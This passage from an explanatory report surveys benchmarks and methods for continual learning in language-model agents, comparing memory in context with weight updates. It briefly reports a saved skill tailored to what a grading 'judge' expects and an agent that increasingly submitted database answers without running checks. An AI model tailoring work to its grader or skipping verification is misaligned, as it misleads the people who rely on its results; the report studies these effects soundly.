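Sales prediction accounts for nearly half of Sonnet's overall result. Its average gain on the other five tasks is about 16%. In each round, the system sees one year of sales from one of three stores and has to forecast five years of demand across all three. It can't estimate a growth rate from a single year. A system with memory can save each year's figures and the code it used to analyse them, and by the third round, when Sonnet's scores rose, it has seen every store once. Averaged over the 12 rounds, Sonnet's forecasting error was 17% of total sales with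 memory and 57% without. Much of this improvement comes from having more data to analyse, though Sonnet still had to reconcile differently labelled files and ignore irrelevant columns.

The overall tie between Mem0 and the full history also hides differences between tasks. Mem0 was better on databases and code, and worse on sales and the radio spectrum. A database question may need only a few stored facts, which a search can supply. The radio task needs the whole list of channels seen so far, and Mem0, which retrieves ten memories at a time, could easily miss some. The paper doesn't test this explanation, but if it is right, no single kind of memory suits every task.

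All the systems learned little from the cohort studies task. A system receives data from five medical studies in turn, each with a biased sample of patients and its own names for the variables. After each batch, it estimates survival for 36 groups of patients, some of which can't be observed in the current study. The specialists who reviewed the task thought the underlying pattern was learnable, but Asawa and colleagues found that no system extracted it. One possible reason is that the systems never learn their scores and can only check whether the studies agree with one another. Asawa listed feedback as a requirement for a test of continual learning.

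The same task shows how misleading gain can be by itself. Sonnet with the notepad had the largest raw gain of any system on cohort studies, but also the lowest reward. Its total rose from −1.58 to −0.78, still below the zero it would have scored by predicting the study's average survival rate for every group. Asawa acknowledged in the talk that a system can get a high gain by starting out badly, so his team reports gain, reward and cost together.

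In poker, models sometimes won less when they had memory of earlier hands. Over 120 hands, Sonnet won 317 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) with no memory, 115 with a notepad and 340 with its full history. GPT-5.4, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash all won less with their full histories than with no memory. The opponents follow fixed rules, and one of them never folds or bluffs, so a few hands should be enough to suggest a better strategy.

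The results suggest that these systems learned best when they could improve by keeping records, and worst when they had to infer a general pattern from scattered or noisy evidence. The evidence is limited because there are only one or two tasks of each kind and the poker results vary a lot between runs.

### Stability, plasticity and two failures

Asawa and colleagues also split normalised gain into two parts that add up to the total. Stability measures gain on the first problem after each change of conditions, when the system has only its older experience to rely on. Plasticity measures gain on the remaining problems, when the system has had some practice under the new conditions. Each part counts in proportion to its number of problems.

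By this measure, Sonnet with the notepad was the most stable system, while the gains of the full-history systems and Claude Code came more from plasticity. ACE and GPT-5.4 with its full history showed almost no stability. Their gains came mainly from repeated practice under the same conditions and largely disappeared when the conditions changed. However, the stability figures are based on very few problems. In the database task, only question 21 tests whether systems retained knowledge after the migration, since they have nothing to remember before question 1.

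In the database task, the team often saw systems hold on to early false beliefs despite being told that their answers were wrong. In sales prediction, one system had the opposite fault and overreacted to its latest result. After scoring 0.945 out of 1, it concluded that it had overestimated demand for several products in New York, including a king-size bed frame, and flattened its forecast for the frame to about 228 a year. The next score was almost the same, 0.936, but the system now concluded that it had guessed too low. Its new forecast started at 321 frames and grew by 16% a year to reach 580. A more careful forecaster would have used the earlier years of New York sales to choose a forecast between the two.

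The second example comes from the fifteenth cohort study. The system recognised that the study resembled one it had seen two rounds before and reused its approach. But 28 of the 36 patient groups depended on variables, such as family history and education, that earlier studies had included and this one lacked. The system decided that these groups belonged to another study's definitions and "don't apply here", then gave all 28 the same survival estimates. It scored 0.005, almost no better than the crude guess. Asawa and colleagues classify this as a failure of plasticity, though it could equally be a failure of stability, which they define as using old knowledge.

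### What the benchmark leaves open

Each sequence contains 12 to 120 problems, far fewer than an employee handles in a year. This favours systems that keep their full history, because most or all of it still fits in the context. Asawa said these systems might do worse over hundreds or thousands of problems, and his team plans longer sequences. A later section covers longer runs of other kinds.

The team did not test any systems that update their weights. Asawa expects such methods to matter most in the long run, but he doubted that many could yet handle realistic tasks, and his team had limited access to chips. The paper reports no human scores, so readers cannot tell whether a person would gain 30% or 80% on the same tasks. According to Snorkel AI's public leaderboard, *Continual Learning Bench*, the company is helping to measure human performance on some of the tasks.

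In autumn 2026 the leaderboard still listed only the original twelve systems, none more recent than Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, although Snorkel AI had already tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on other benchmarks. It also lacked Claude Fable 5, for which Anthropic lists memory among the improvements. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose so steeply between March and September that the results for these older models may be a poor guide to how the autumn models would perform.

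The leaderboard uses a different scale from the paper, so later entries will need to be compared with the leaderboard's own figures. Sonnet with its full history has an average gain of 0.241 on the leaderboard, level with Claude Code, and 25.4% in the paper. The difference is larger for Opus 4.7, whose reward is 0.183 on the leaderboard and 10.2% in the paper. Both sources give identical scores for the radio task, so the discrepancy probably comes from how they combine the tasks.

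## Job assignments and repeated games: learning over longer runs

The strongest models of autumn 2026 improve with practice over runs of many hours. In July, practice made no measurable difference on Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, which uses a long and obscure board game. In October, in one version of the test, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more of the game's 21 objectives when it could practise first. The skills and lessons that systems write for themselves help less than one might expect, and keeping a plain record of earlier work usually helps about as much. The most realistic test of long work, a set of professional assignments, is weak evidence about learning because its designers have not run it with the systems' memory wiped.

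### Ladders of professional assignments

*Continual Learning Exam* contains 120 simulated jobs written by more than 50 specialists in 12 occupational domains, such as finance, law, healthcare and engineering. Each job has five assignments, and a system has to pass one to reach the next. In one job, a chip company still uses an old version of a processor design. The system lists the bug fixes that the company has missed, then uses the list to explain why one of the chip's counters gives wrong readings. It then adapts the fixes to the old design, prepares the result for a security review, and writes up the known faults for customers. It works with real files and with simulated versions of applications such as email, Slack and GitHub.

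An evaluation agent, itself an AI system, grades each submission against a checklist written by the specialists, opening the files and applications to look for evidence. A checklist has 27 items on average, and missing a single item fails the level. On a sample of 732 items, the agent agreed with human graders 96.9% of the time. If the disagreements fell at random, a checklist of average length would contain at least one of them 58% of the time. Verdicts on whole submissions probably differ less often than that, since errors tend to cluster on difficult items and many disagreements wouldn't change the verdict. But the paper gives no agreement rate for whole submissions.

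The team tested 17 combinations of model and harness. Each worked through all the ladders in the same order. Its weights stayed fixed, but it could carry notes and skills from one ladder to the next. In the first run, a system had one attempt at each level. In the second, a system that failed a level was told which part of the checklist it had missed and could try once more.

| Harness and model | Levels cleared, one attempt | Levels cleared, feedback and second attempt | Ladders finished, second run |
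|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 42.2% | 47.7% | 23.3% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.0% | 40.2% | 19.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.8% | 33.2% | 17.5% |
| Hermes Agent, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 25.3% | 33.7% | 15.8% |
| Hermes Agent, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.8% | 27.3% | 13.3% |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.3% | 10.0% | 3.3% |

The harness made a large difference. The six models that ran in both Hermes Agent and OpenClaw averaged 28.2% in the second run with Hermes Agent and 16.8% with OpenClaw. Newer models were not always better. In Hermes Agent, Google's Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash cleared 23.5%, 33.7% and 30.7% of levels.

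### Learning or harder work

A system that learned nothing could have produced scores like those of Opus 5. If it had a 75% chance of passing each assignment it attempted, regardless of earlier results, it would be expected to finish 23.7% of the five-level ladders (0.75⁵). It would clear 45.8% of all levels, because a failure ends the ladder and the remaining levels count as failed. Opus 5 finished 23.3% of the ladders and cleared 47.7% of the levels.

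In the second run, the median pass rate rose from 55% at level two to 80% at level five, counting at each level only the ladders where a system had reached it. This happened even though the average checklist doubles in length from the first level to the last. But ladders where a system does poorly drop out along the way, which can raise the pass rate without any learning. For example, if a system passes 90% of assignments in half the ladders and 50% in the other half, its pass rate will climb from 70% at the first level to 87% at the fifth. *Continual Learning Exam* warns about this effect. Opus 5's pass rate did not climb steadily; at the five levels it was 86%, 66%, 69%, 85% and 70%.

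The difference between the two runs doesn't show how much the systems learned from experience either. Feedback and a second attempt raised the median system's score by 5.3 percentage points, and Sonnet 5 went from 8 finished ladders to 23, but some of that improvement would probably have come from a second attempt alone. The simulated applications also keep files and records from earlier levels. In 88 of the 120 ladders, the instructions or checklists refer to such files, so a system can open a spreadsheet from an earlier level without having learned anything from making it.

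The paper points out that it lacks a matched run in which the harness is reset before each job. The software can also start a system at any level with the necessary files supplied, which would allow a test within ladders. If systems passed level five more often after doing the first four levels themselves than when started there, that would be much better evidence of learning.

### Practice at unfamiliar games

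Repeated games make improvement easier to see because the player faces the same kind of challenge each time. For *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 text games with hidden and often counterintuitive rules. In an office game, for example, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. The player chooses from a list of actions, reads what happened and gets a score at the end. It plays most games five times and the five hardest ten times, and every playthrough counts.

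Scores are percentages of the best result known or estimated to be possible. The gain in the next table is the average score over the last few playthroughs minus the average over the first few (three each for games with ten playthroughs, two each for the others). It compares early and late play within one run, unlike the gain in Continual Learning Bench. Models used the OpenCode coding harness unless the table names another.

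| Player | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 62.3 | +27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 54.8 | +22.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.8 | +21.3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 51.1 | +25.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.1 | +14.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 39.9 | +10.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 22.3 | +9.2 |
| Best person at each game | 53.5 | +21.6 |
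| Average person | 31.2 | +10.4 |

The strongest models improve by about five points per playthrough. Most of this improvement appears to come from memory. In a simpler harness that discarded everything between playthroughs, Opus 5 got slightly worse over time and the Chinese model Kimi K3 hardly changed.

Newer models usually learned more, although Gemini 3.7 Flash gained only about half as much as Gemini 3.5 Flash. Changing the harness could matter as much as changing the model. Moving GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenCode to OpenAI's Codex brought it almost level with the newer Astra in OpenCode.

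Epoch AI tests learning over longer games with Earthborne Rangers, in which a player builds a deck of cards and explores a wilderness. The part used in the test takes an experienced person two to four hours. A model plays eight times for practice and then twice for a score, and the better score counts. It can keep notes in a folder, which it needs because the harness compacts its context many times during a run. To measure how much practice helped, Epoch AI compared these results with those of models that got only two playthroughs and had to score as highly as possible from the start.

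At the end of July this difference was zero or negative for the models tested. By October, several leading models were gaining two or three objectives from practice, and Opus 5.5 gained five in one setting. Better notes seem to be part of the reason. In July an outside auditor, Generality Labs, had found that the models' notes contained contradictions and were filled with anecdotes instead of strategy. It suggested making models reorganise their notes regularly, but Epoch AI declined because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it wants to measure. Running 18 playthroughs instead of ten added little to the results.

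Keeping more of the session in context did not always help. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher (nearly three more objectives) when the harness compacted the session history at 250,000 tokens (word fragments) instead of near the model's limit. Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower with the earlier compaction.

Epoch AI has not published its learning analyses since September. The public charts no longer show how scores change across playthroughs, how much models improve compared with runs without practice, how much a strategy guide helps, or how varied the models' decks are.

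Epoch AI also banned a card in September after GPT-6 Astra used it to avoid much of the travel and fatigue that make the game difficult. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch AI wanted to measure broader ability, not just the ability to find "one weird trick", and its checks suggested that the ban barely affected other leading models. But discovering a powerful card through play is a form of learning, so the scores under the ban may not reflect everything Astra can learn.

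### Comparison with people

Li and colleagues conclude that the best people outperform the best models. For each game, they recruited 21 to 30 college students and selected the top performer. These players' best scores averaged 84.3, against 81.8 for Opus 5 in Claude Code. This compares the luckiest or most talented of about 25 people in each game with a model's average over three trials. Opus 5 in Claude Code had a higher average score and gain than even these selected players. The average student learned about as much as Gemini 3.7 Flash. Code helped models in games that required precise calculation, and students could not use it.

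The best players seemed more willing to change their approach. After a worse playthrough, they set a new personal best on the next attempt in 13 of 39 cases, while Opus 5 did so in 52 of 238. Opus 5 was tested in six simpler set-ups, one without memory between playthroughs, so its results probably understate how well current products recover.

Epoch AI paid 15 people with varied experience to play Earthborne Rangers through a text interface like the one the models used. It recruited them through its staff's personal and professional networks, and 13 remained in the final data. The best human score was a perfect 21. Since Astra's release, leading models have on average beaten the median person and have occasionally matched the best.

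The two groups' learning is harder to compare. Epoch AI measured human learning by comparing each person's first two playthroughs with their final two, because it couldn't erase what people had learned and have them start over. People knew that their early games didn't count, which might make their improvement look larger, but Epoch AI found no one who didn't take those games seriously.

### Learning a rule or remembering a move

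To test whether models had learned the rules or only memorised moves, Li and colleagues ran ten of the games in two versions. One repeated exactly the same situation, while the other changed details such as the characters or menus but kept the rules.

On the repeated version, Sonnet 5 improved faster than Opus 5, gaining 4.9 points per playthrough to Opus's 4.1. When the details changed, Sonnet's rate fell to 2.2 and Opus's only to 3.5. An ordinary set of repeated tasks would therefore have made Sonnet look like the better learner. In the office game, Opus learned which objects on a boss's desk signalled which preferences and applied this to new bosses, while Sonnet tested each new boss's preferences again.

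Weaker models sometimes retained a choice but not the reason for it. In a game about choosing dishes for a king, GPT-5 Mini kept serving whatever came first on the menu, even though the menu changed and the king had already rejected dishes listed first. Kimi K3 compared the accepted dishes and found that sourness didn't matter.

### Saved skills

Agent products now let models save "skills", text files with instructions for a type of task. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these files help with later work. The researchers arranged 100 subtasks from easy to hard in each of five domains (law, finance, healthcare, mathematics and office work). The finance sequence starts with reading a company's cash holdings from a table and builds up to calculating its cost of capital with a program. After each subtask, the system got feedback and could write or revise a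 skill. In an independent run, the researchers wiped the system's history and skills before every subtask.

Working in sequence raised the average score from 0.44 to 0.51 out of 1, and scores improved in 13 of 15 combinations of model and domain. The models, GPT-4o, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7, were fairly old.

The improvement came mainly from keeping earlier context and feedback, not from the saved skills. Guan and colleagues added a third condition in which the system kept its earlier context and feedback but couldn't write skills. They ran it on the two newer models in three domains, comparing only subtasks with valid answers. The average was 0.469 for independent runs, 0.585 with context and feedback, and 0.582 with a skill library as well.

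The library helped somewhat when an answer had to be exactly right. It beat context alone in five of six comparisons and tied in the other, but judging from the published scores, the gain was only about seven more correct answers out of 158. On tasks that a program checked, it also did as well or better in five of six comparisons. On open-ended questions it did worse in five of six, perhaps because old procedures made the answers too rigid.

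Some of the saved skills are partly about what the grader expects. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote one that includes a warning against reporting cash alone when the "judge" expects cash plus short-term investments. Knowing what a client means by "cash" is useful at work, but it is a smaller achievement than getting better at finance.

Writing more skills did not lead to more learning. GPT-4o wrote 384 skills and GPT-5.3-Codex wrote 205, but GPT-5.3-Codex reused its skills more often, and another AI model rated them higher (7.9 against 5.7). Guan and colleagues think GPT-4o saved many narrow procedures when it should have combined them into general ones.

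Li and colleagues also used the text games to test a method that saves reusable workflows from successful playthroughs, similar to a skill library. It raised scores by an average of 0.8 points across three models, compared with 11.4 for keeping the full record and 10.0 for writing short lessons after every playthrough. With Opus 5, however, the full record and the better methods of writing lessons were within a point of each other.

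Written lessons can also preserve a mistake. In a game about making gems, after one combination failed, a system that rewrites its own instructions added a rule never to try a whole class of combinations, one of which would have worked. A model with the full record can still identify that the rule is based on a single failure.

| Test | What it holds constant | Models | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
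| *Continual Learning Exam* | Weights, assignments and their order; no comparison with memory wiped | 11 models in 17 set-ups, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, plus two further Gemini versions | Best system cleared 47.7% of levels; the contribution of learning is unknown |
| Learn2Play Bench, by Li and colleagues | Weights and hidden rules; the situation repeats in some games and changes in others | 11 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | Strong models gained 20 points or more; most improved more slowly when details changed |
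| EBR-bench, by Epoch AI | Game and scoring; practice runs compared with runs without practice | Successive leading models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | No measurable gain in July; two to five objectives by October |
| ContinualSkillBench, by Guan and colleagues | Weights, subtasks and their order; context and feedback tested with and without a skill library | GPT-4o, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 | Experience usually helped; the skill library added nothing on average |

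## Storing new experience in the context or in the weights

The systems in the last two sections kept their weights fixed, so they stored what they learned in their context or their notes. Researchers have also tried to store new experience in the weights. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, though several methods from 2025 and 2026 greatly reduce it. In a direct comparison from November 2026, a small model still improved more by learning through its context than through its weights. It solved 28.8% of tasks without learning, 37.0% when it learned only through its weights, 49.4% only through its context, and 51.6% through both.

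### Why new training damages old abilities

Imagine a network with a single weight, *w*, that has to handle two tasks. Its loss, or error, is (w − 1)² on task A and (w + 1)² on task B, so A needs w = 1 and B needs w = −1. The network has already learned A and now trains only on B. Each step moves *w* in the direction that reduces B's loss:

w ← w − 0.25 × 2(w + 1)

| Training steps on B | w | Loss on A | Loss on B |
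|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | −0.75 | 3.06 | 0.06 |
| Many | −1 | 4 | 0 |

A's loss rises from 0 to 4 because the calculation doesn't include it. Training on both tasks together would settle at w = 0, with a loss of 1 on each. Another option is to penalise movement away from the old value. If the network adds a third of A's loss to B's, it stops at w = −0.5, having learned most of B and forgotten a little less of A. The network can't do both tasks perfectly while they depend on one weight, but it could with a second weight.

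Real networks have billions of weights, so two tasks can use different ones. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* gives this as part of the reason larger models forget less. In wider networks, the adjustments for different tasks overlap less, and pretraining reduces forgetting further. Developers already train language models in several stages on very different data, which wouldn't work if each stage erased the results of the one before. The essay also says that a falling score on an old task can exaggerate how much the network has lost. Its earlier layers often still hold the information, and retraining the output layers can recover the ability fairly easily.

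### Loss of plasticity

A network can also become worse at learning new things. One common type of unit multiplies its input by a weight and outputs zero whenever the result is negative. If its inputs are always positive and earlier training has pushed the weight to −0.5, the output is always zero. Moving the weight to −0.49 leaves the output at zero, so training gets no signal about which way to adjust it. The unit stays stuck unless something resets it, even if it would be useful for a later task. A network with many stuck units has less capacity left for learning.

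Dohare and colleagues studied this loss of plasticity in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. Language models already use standard techniques that reduce it, including normalization layers, which keep signals within a normal range, and weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero. Some researchers also think experiments exaggerate the problem because they switch abruptly between tasks, whereas most real environments change gradually.

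### Updating a few memory slots

If forgetting comes from shared weights, one remedy is to store new facts in weights that the model uses for little else. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) replaced one layer of a model with a memory of a million slots. The model looks up only a few slots for each token, so different subjects use partly different slots.

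When new text arrives, the method counts how often the model uses each slot and compares this with 1,000 batches of ordinary pre-training text. It gives each slot *i* a score:

score(i) = (slot's share of all lookups) × log(1,001 / (nᵢ + 1))

Here nᵢ is the number of ordinary batches that use the slot. A slot used in all 1,000 probably does something general, such as handling grammar. Its score is zero however often the new text uses it, because log(1) = 0, so it is very unlikely to change. For a slot used in only nine, the logarithm is about 4.6. The method then trains the highest-scoring slots and freezes the rest of the model.

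Lin and colleagues taught a 1.3-billion-parameter model 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time, by training it on many paraphrases of each. They then tested it on a separate set of questions, Natural Questions. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights and by 71% with LoRA, a popular method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The score fell by only 11% with the sparse method, and the model learned at least as many of the new facts. The method needed to update only 500 slots per batch to achieve this.

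The percentages make the difference between the methods look larger than it is. Judging by runs that barely changed the small model, it scored only about 0.14 out of 1 on the separate questions before learning the new facts. The training algorithm also mattered. Lin and colleagues used the best-performing algorithm for each method, and the one they used for LoRA made it learn more but also forget more. With the simpler algorithm used for the sparse method, LoRA's best run lost only about a third of the score on the separate questions, although it also learned fewer facts.

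The original method needs a model built with memory slots. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added memory slots to pretrained models and again found minimal forgetting, while full fine-tuning severely damaged mathematical reasoning. In both papers, the models mainly learned facts, which a system could also look up in a file. Lin and colleagues say the larger aim is for models to improve through experience, for example at programming, but they had not tested this.

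### Training on the model's own answers

Self-distillation uses a model's ability to learn in context to change its weights. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), one copy of a model, the teacher, gets a question with an expert's example in its context. Another copy, the student, gets only the question and writes an answer. Training then moves the student's probabilities for each token towards the teacher's, until the student no longer needs the example to do the task.

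Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce someone else's text, which may be very different from anything it would write. In self-distillation, both the answer and the target come from the model itself, so the weights probably need to change less. According to the paper, learning from the model's own answers substantially reduces forgetting but does not eliminate it. The method took about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. It also relies on the model being good at learning in context, since otherwise the student can learn little from the teacher.

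*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tested a version of self-distillation in which the teacher was the model from the previous stage of training. An 8-billion-parameter model learned to use tools, then to answer financial questions, then biology questions, with 500 examples of each. Of the eight methods in the study, only self-distillation finished with all three scores at or above where they had started. Self-distillation did badly at learning facts that had changed on Wikipedia. Over three rounds of updates, its score on facts that had not changed fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. According to the paper, the model blended the new facts with its earlier beliefs and so corrupted facts that should have stayed the same.

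Reinforcement learning also uses the model's own answers. One widely used form, GRPO, has the model make several attempts at a task and compares each reward with the group's average. If four of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. Training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failures less likely. If all 16 fail with the same reward, none differs from the average, so the model learns nothing from them.

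GRPO can train a model on one subject after another without visible forgetting. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), a study of the limits of self-distillation, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. The model's average on ten tests rose from 61.6% to 69.9%. Its score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 44.7% after the mathematics stage to 57.3% after the other three stages. Later training may have helped earlier skills because these subjects all reward careful reasoning.

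### Learning while reading, and during "sleep"

A model can also change its weights as it reads. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) describes a model that keeps predicting the next token in its context and adjusts its weights to reduce its errors, which compresses what it has read into the weights. Developers choose starting weights that adapt well through these updates. A standard model refers back to the whole context for each new token, so it reads more slowly as the context grows. With a context of 128,000 tokens, the model that updates its weights ran 2.7 times faster than a standard one.

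This reduces the computation needed to read long documents, which is different from accumulating knowledge over months. A related method, In-place TTT, resets the weights before each new input. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* found that In-place TTT forgot little across stages but also learned almost nothing that carried over.

In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Google researchers Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) propose a separate "sleep" phase for making temporary learning permanent. Some parts of their model change quickly and others slowly. During sleep, the model activates new parameters in a slower part and trains them to reproduce what the faster part has learned. The faster part can then take in new material without erasing the old. In a second step, "dreaming", the model generates its own practice material and learns to produce the kind that improves its performance.

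In one test, models learned to translate from Manchu and Kalamang, two languages absent from their pre-training. A model that relied only on its context did much worse when it learned the languages in sequence than when it learned either alone. With three levels of consolidation, it did nearly as well in sequence as it had on each language separately. Ordinary fine-tuning did worse than context alone on at least one of the languages.

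Behrouz and colleagues also trained a model on 200 passages and then asked it questions without showing it the text:

| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 31.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the passages | 32.0% |
| SEAL, in which a model writes its own training data | 43.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 36.2% |
| Full sleep method | 46.2% |

Dreaming accounts for 10 of the full method's 14 points of improvement, so most of the benefit in this test came from better practice material, which SEAL also provides, rather than from the new way of storing it. The next section covers SEAL and other systems that choose their own updates.

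Researchers use "sleep" for more than one technique. In *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026), a model stores older context in a set of fast-changing weights by processing it repeatedly before dropping it. Longer sleep improved the model's reasoning about the dropped text on artificial tasks and a mathematics benchmark. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (November 2026) questions whether such results show that sleep would help ordinary language models adapt better.

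### Context and weights on the same tasks

These methods were evaluated with different tests, so their results provide little evidence about whether experience is better stored in the weights or in the context. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) compared the two directly in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*. They gave Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, four sequences of related tasks: 22 bugs in one Python project, 21 jobs in a file system, 22 measurements in a simulated laboratory and 44 faulty queries to one financial database. They ran the tasks in each sequence in five different orders.

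Only the model's first 16 attempts at each task counted towards its score. The model then learned from the results and made at least 16 more attempts at the same task, which gave it further experience. The score therefore measures whether earlier tasks helped with a new one.

The model learned in context from full records of its earlier attempts, up to about 76,000 tokens. It learned through its weights using a LoRA adapter, trained with either GRPO or a form of self-distillation in which the teacher saw a successful attempt or the grader's feedback. The table shows the context method with the best average, which kept one successful attempt per task until it reached the token limit.

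| Where the model stored experience | Code | Files | Laboratory | Database | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| Weights, by self-distillation | 16.8% | 44.8% | 19.2% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| Weights, by GRPO | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Context | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| Context and self-distillation | 35.2% | 76.8% | 50.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
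| Context and GRPO | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

Context alone added 20.6 points to the average, compared with 8.2 for GRPO alone. Adding GRPO to the best context method added only 2.2 points more, not much larger than the uncertainty in the averages. GRPO helped most where the context method was weakest. With one method that also kept failed attempts and filled its space early, GRPO added 6.3 points and improved the result in all 20 runs.

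Weight updates may matter more over longer sequences. On the database tasks, the longest of the four sequences, GRPO alone slightly outperformed context alone. Mirtaheri and colleagues also ran sequences of 32 and 64 tasks, in which adding GRPO to context gained 6.4 and 4.3 points, but these results are weak evidence because they tried only one order of each. Better selection of memories could also make context more effective, as Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *Evolving Memory, Learning to Meta-Control* with a system that learns when to use its memories.

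With past attempts in context, the model stopped looking up things it already knew, such as how each application worked, and finished faster. But it also skipped checks that the new task needed. On the database, it increasingly submitted answers without running any queries. Training with GRPO restored much of this checking, and the model still avoided most of the unnecessary lookups.

One file-system sequence ended with an electricity bill of $119 to split between the user and three roommates. With context alone, the model's first attempt requested $31.25 from each roommate and submitted without checking. When also trained with GRPO, the model calculated the correct share of $29.75 and read back all three payment requests before submitting. It succeeded in all 16 attempts, compared with ten of 16 with context alone. The model had learned how to do such jobs from the records in its context,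 and it also learned to check its work from the GRPO rewards.

The study has two important limits. Qwen3.5-9B is far smaller than the leading models, which may learn better in context or respond differently to training. And the main test measures improvement within one environment, so it doesn't show how much general ability the model loses when its weights are updated.

### When the weights have to change

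*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* is less favourable to context, concluding that "prompt-based methods alone are insufficient across most regimes". One such method, GEPA, repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions. It raised the score on financial questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of this gain disappeared once the instructions had adapted to biology. GEPA also learned more of the changed Wikipedia facts than any other method, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GRPO learned fewer of the changed facts but did not show this tradeoff.

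The best method depended on what the model had to learn. In another test, the model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020 in order and predicted whether each share price would rise over the next 30 days. Any one report is very weak evidence, so a learner has to combine many. Self-distillation gradually raised accuracy on future years from around 50% to about 62%. GRPO and both prompt methods got worse at predicting later years. The price movements were so noisy that GRPO could easily reward a bad prediction that came true by chance.

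The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they tested different uses of context. Mirtaheri and colleagues kept complete records of attempts in one environment. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* mostly moved a single set of instructions or notes between different subjects or periods, and did not test keeping the full history. Its results are therefore stronger evidence against compressed instructions than against context in general. One of its two prompt methods was ACE, which gave GPT-5.4 less than half the gain of a full history in Continual Learning Bench.

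Both studies suggest that updating the weights is more useful when the lesson is a habit, such as checking one's work, or a faint pattern spread over more examples than the context can hold. For facts such as the layout of a database or how an application works, a record in the context is usually enough. There are exceptions. Mirtaheri and colleagues cite a test of following instructions under adversarial conditions, run by Fallah and colleagues, in which weight updates outperformed context. Fallah and colleagues also introduced CLaaS ("continual learning as a service"), which updates a deployed agent's weights from its experience.

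### The costs of updating a model in use

Learning through the weights takes a lot of computation. In Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiment, GRPO used 32 attempts and eight rounds of weight adjustment for every task. The context methods also had 32 attempts to choose from, so the comparison depends on the agent being able to repeat its work freely. A coding assistant can try a bug fix 32 times in a test copy of the code, but an assistant negotiating with a supplier gets only one attempt. GRPO can't learn from a single attempt because it has no others to compare it with.

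Giving each customer a separate model would also be expensive. At two bytes per weight, a 9-billion-parameter model takes up 18 gigabytes, so copies for 1,000 customers would take up 18 terabytes. Adapters are much cheaper. LoRA can train two matrices of 4,096 by 32 weights instead of a full matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, which is 1/64 as many weights. But the operator still has to store, load and update an adapter for each customer. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes the expense and technical difficulty of such updates as a major practical barrier, though one that should shrink as smaller models become more capable.

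Every update also needs testing, including on abilities it was not supposed to affect. GEPA damaged unchanged facts partly because its checks covered only the changed ones. An update may also depend on the notes that were in context during training. When Mirtaheri and colleagues removed the memory from two agents trained with both methods, the models with only the adapters did worse on the file-system tasks than the original model. A customer who cleared such an assistant's memory could therefore end up with a worse assistant than the original model.

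A model can learn from bad feedback even when no one supplies it deliberately. One of the database tasks asked for the number of loans in two categories, Gold and Non-Gold. The model correctly answered 16 and 154, but the grader rejected the answer because it required 154 first, although the task did not specify an order. All 16 attempts failed, so GRPO had nothing to reinforce. If a few attempts had happened to list 154 first, training would have reinforced that arbitrary order.

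## Systems that write their own training data, code or weights

Researchers decided how the models in the last section should turn experience into changes. Some newer systems make part of that decision themselves. SEAL writes the text it trains on, the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites the software around a model, and in experiments from November 2026, language models edited weights directly. All of these systems improved on their tests, but only the Darwin Gödel Machine offers good evidence that earlier changes made a system better at finding later ones. Even for that system, there is no evidence that the gains grew from round to round.

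### Training data: SEAL

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to rewrite text as notes, much as students do before an exam. Their method, SEAL, has an inner loop in which the model learns from its notes and an outer loop in which it learns to write better ones.

In the inner loop, the model reads a short passage and lists its implications. A passage about a dam that opened in 1936, for example, implies that the dam was not in use in 1930. The researchers fine-tune a copy of the model on the passage and the listed implications, then test the copy with questions about the passage without showing it the text.

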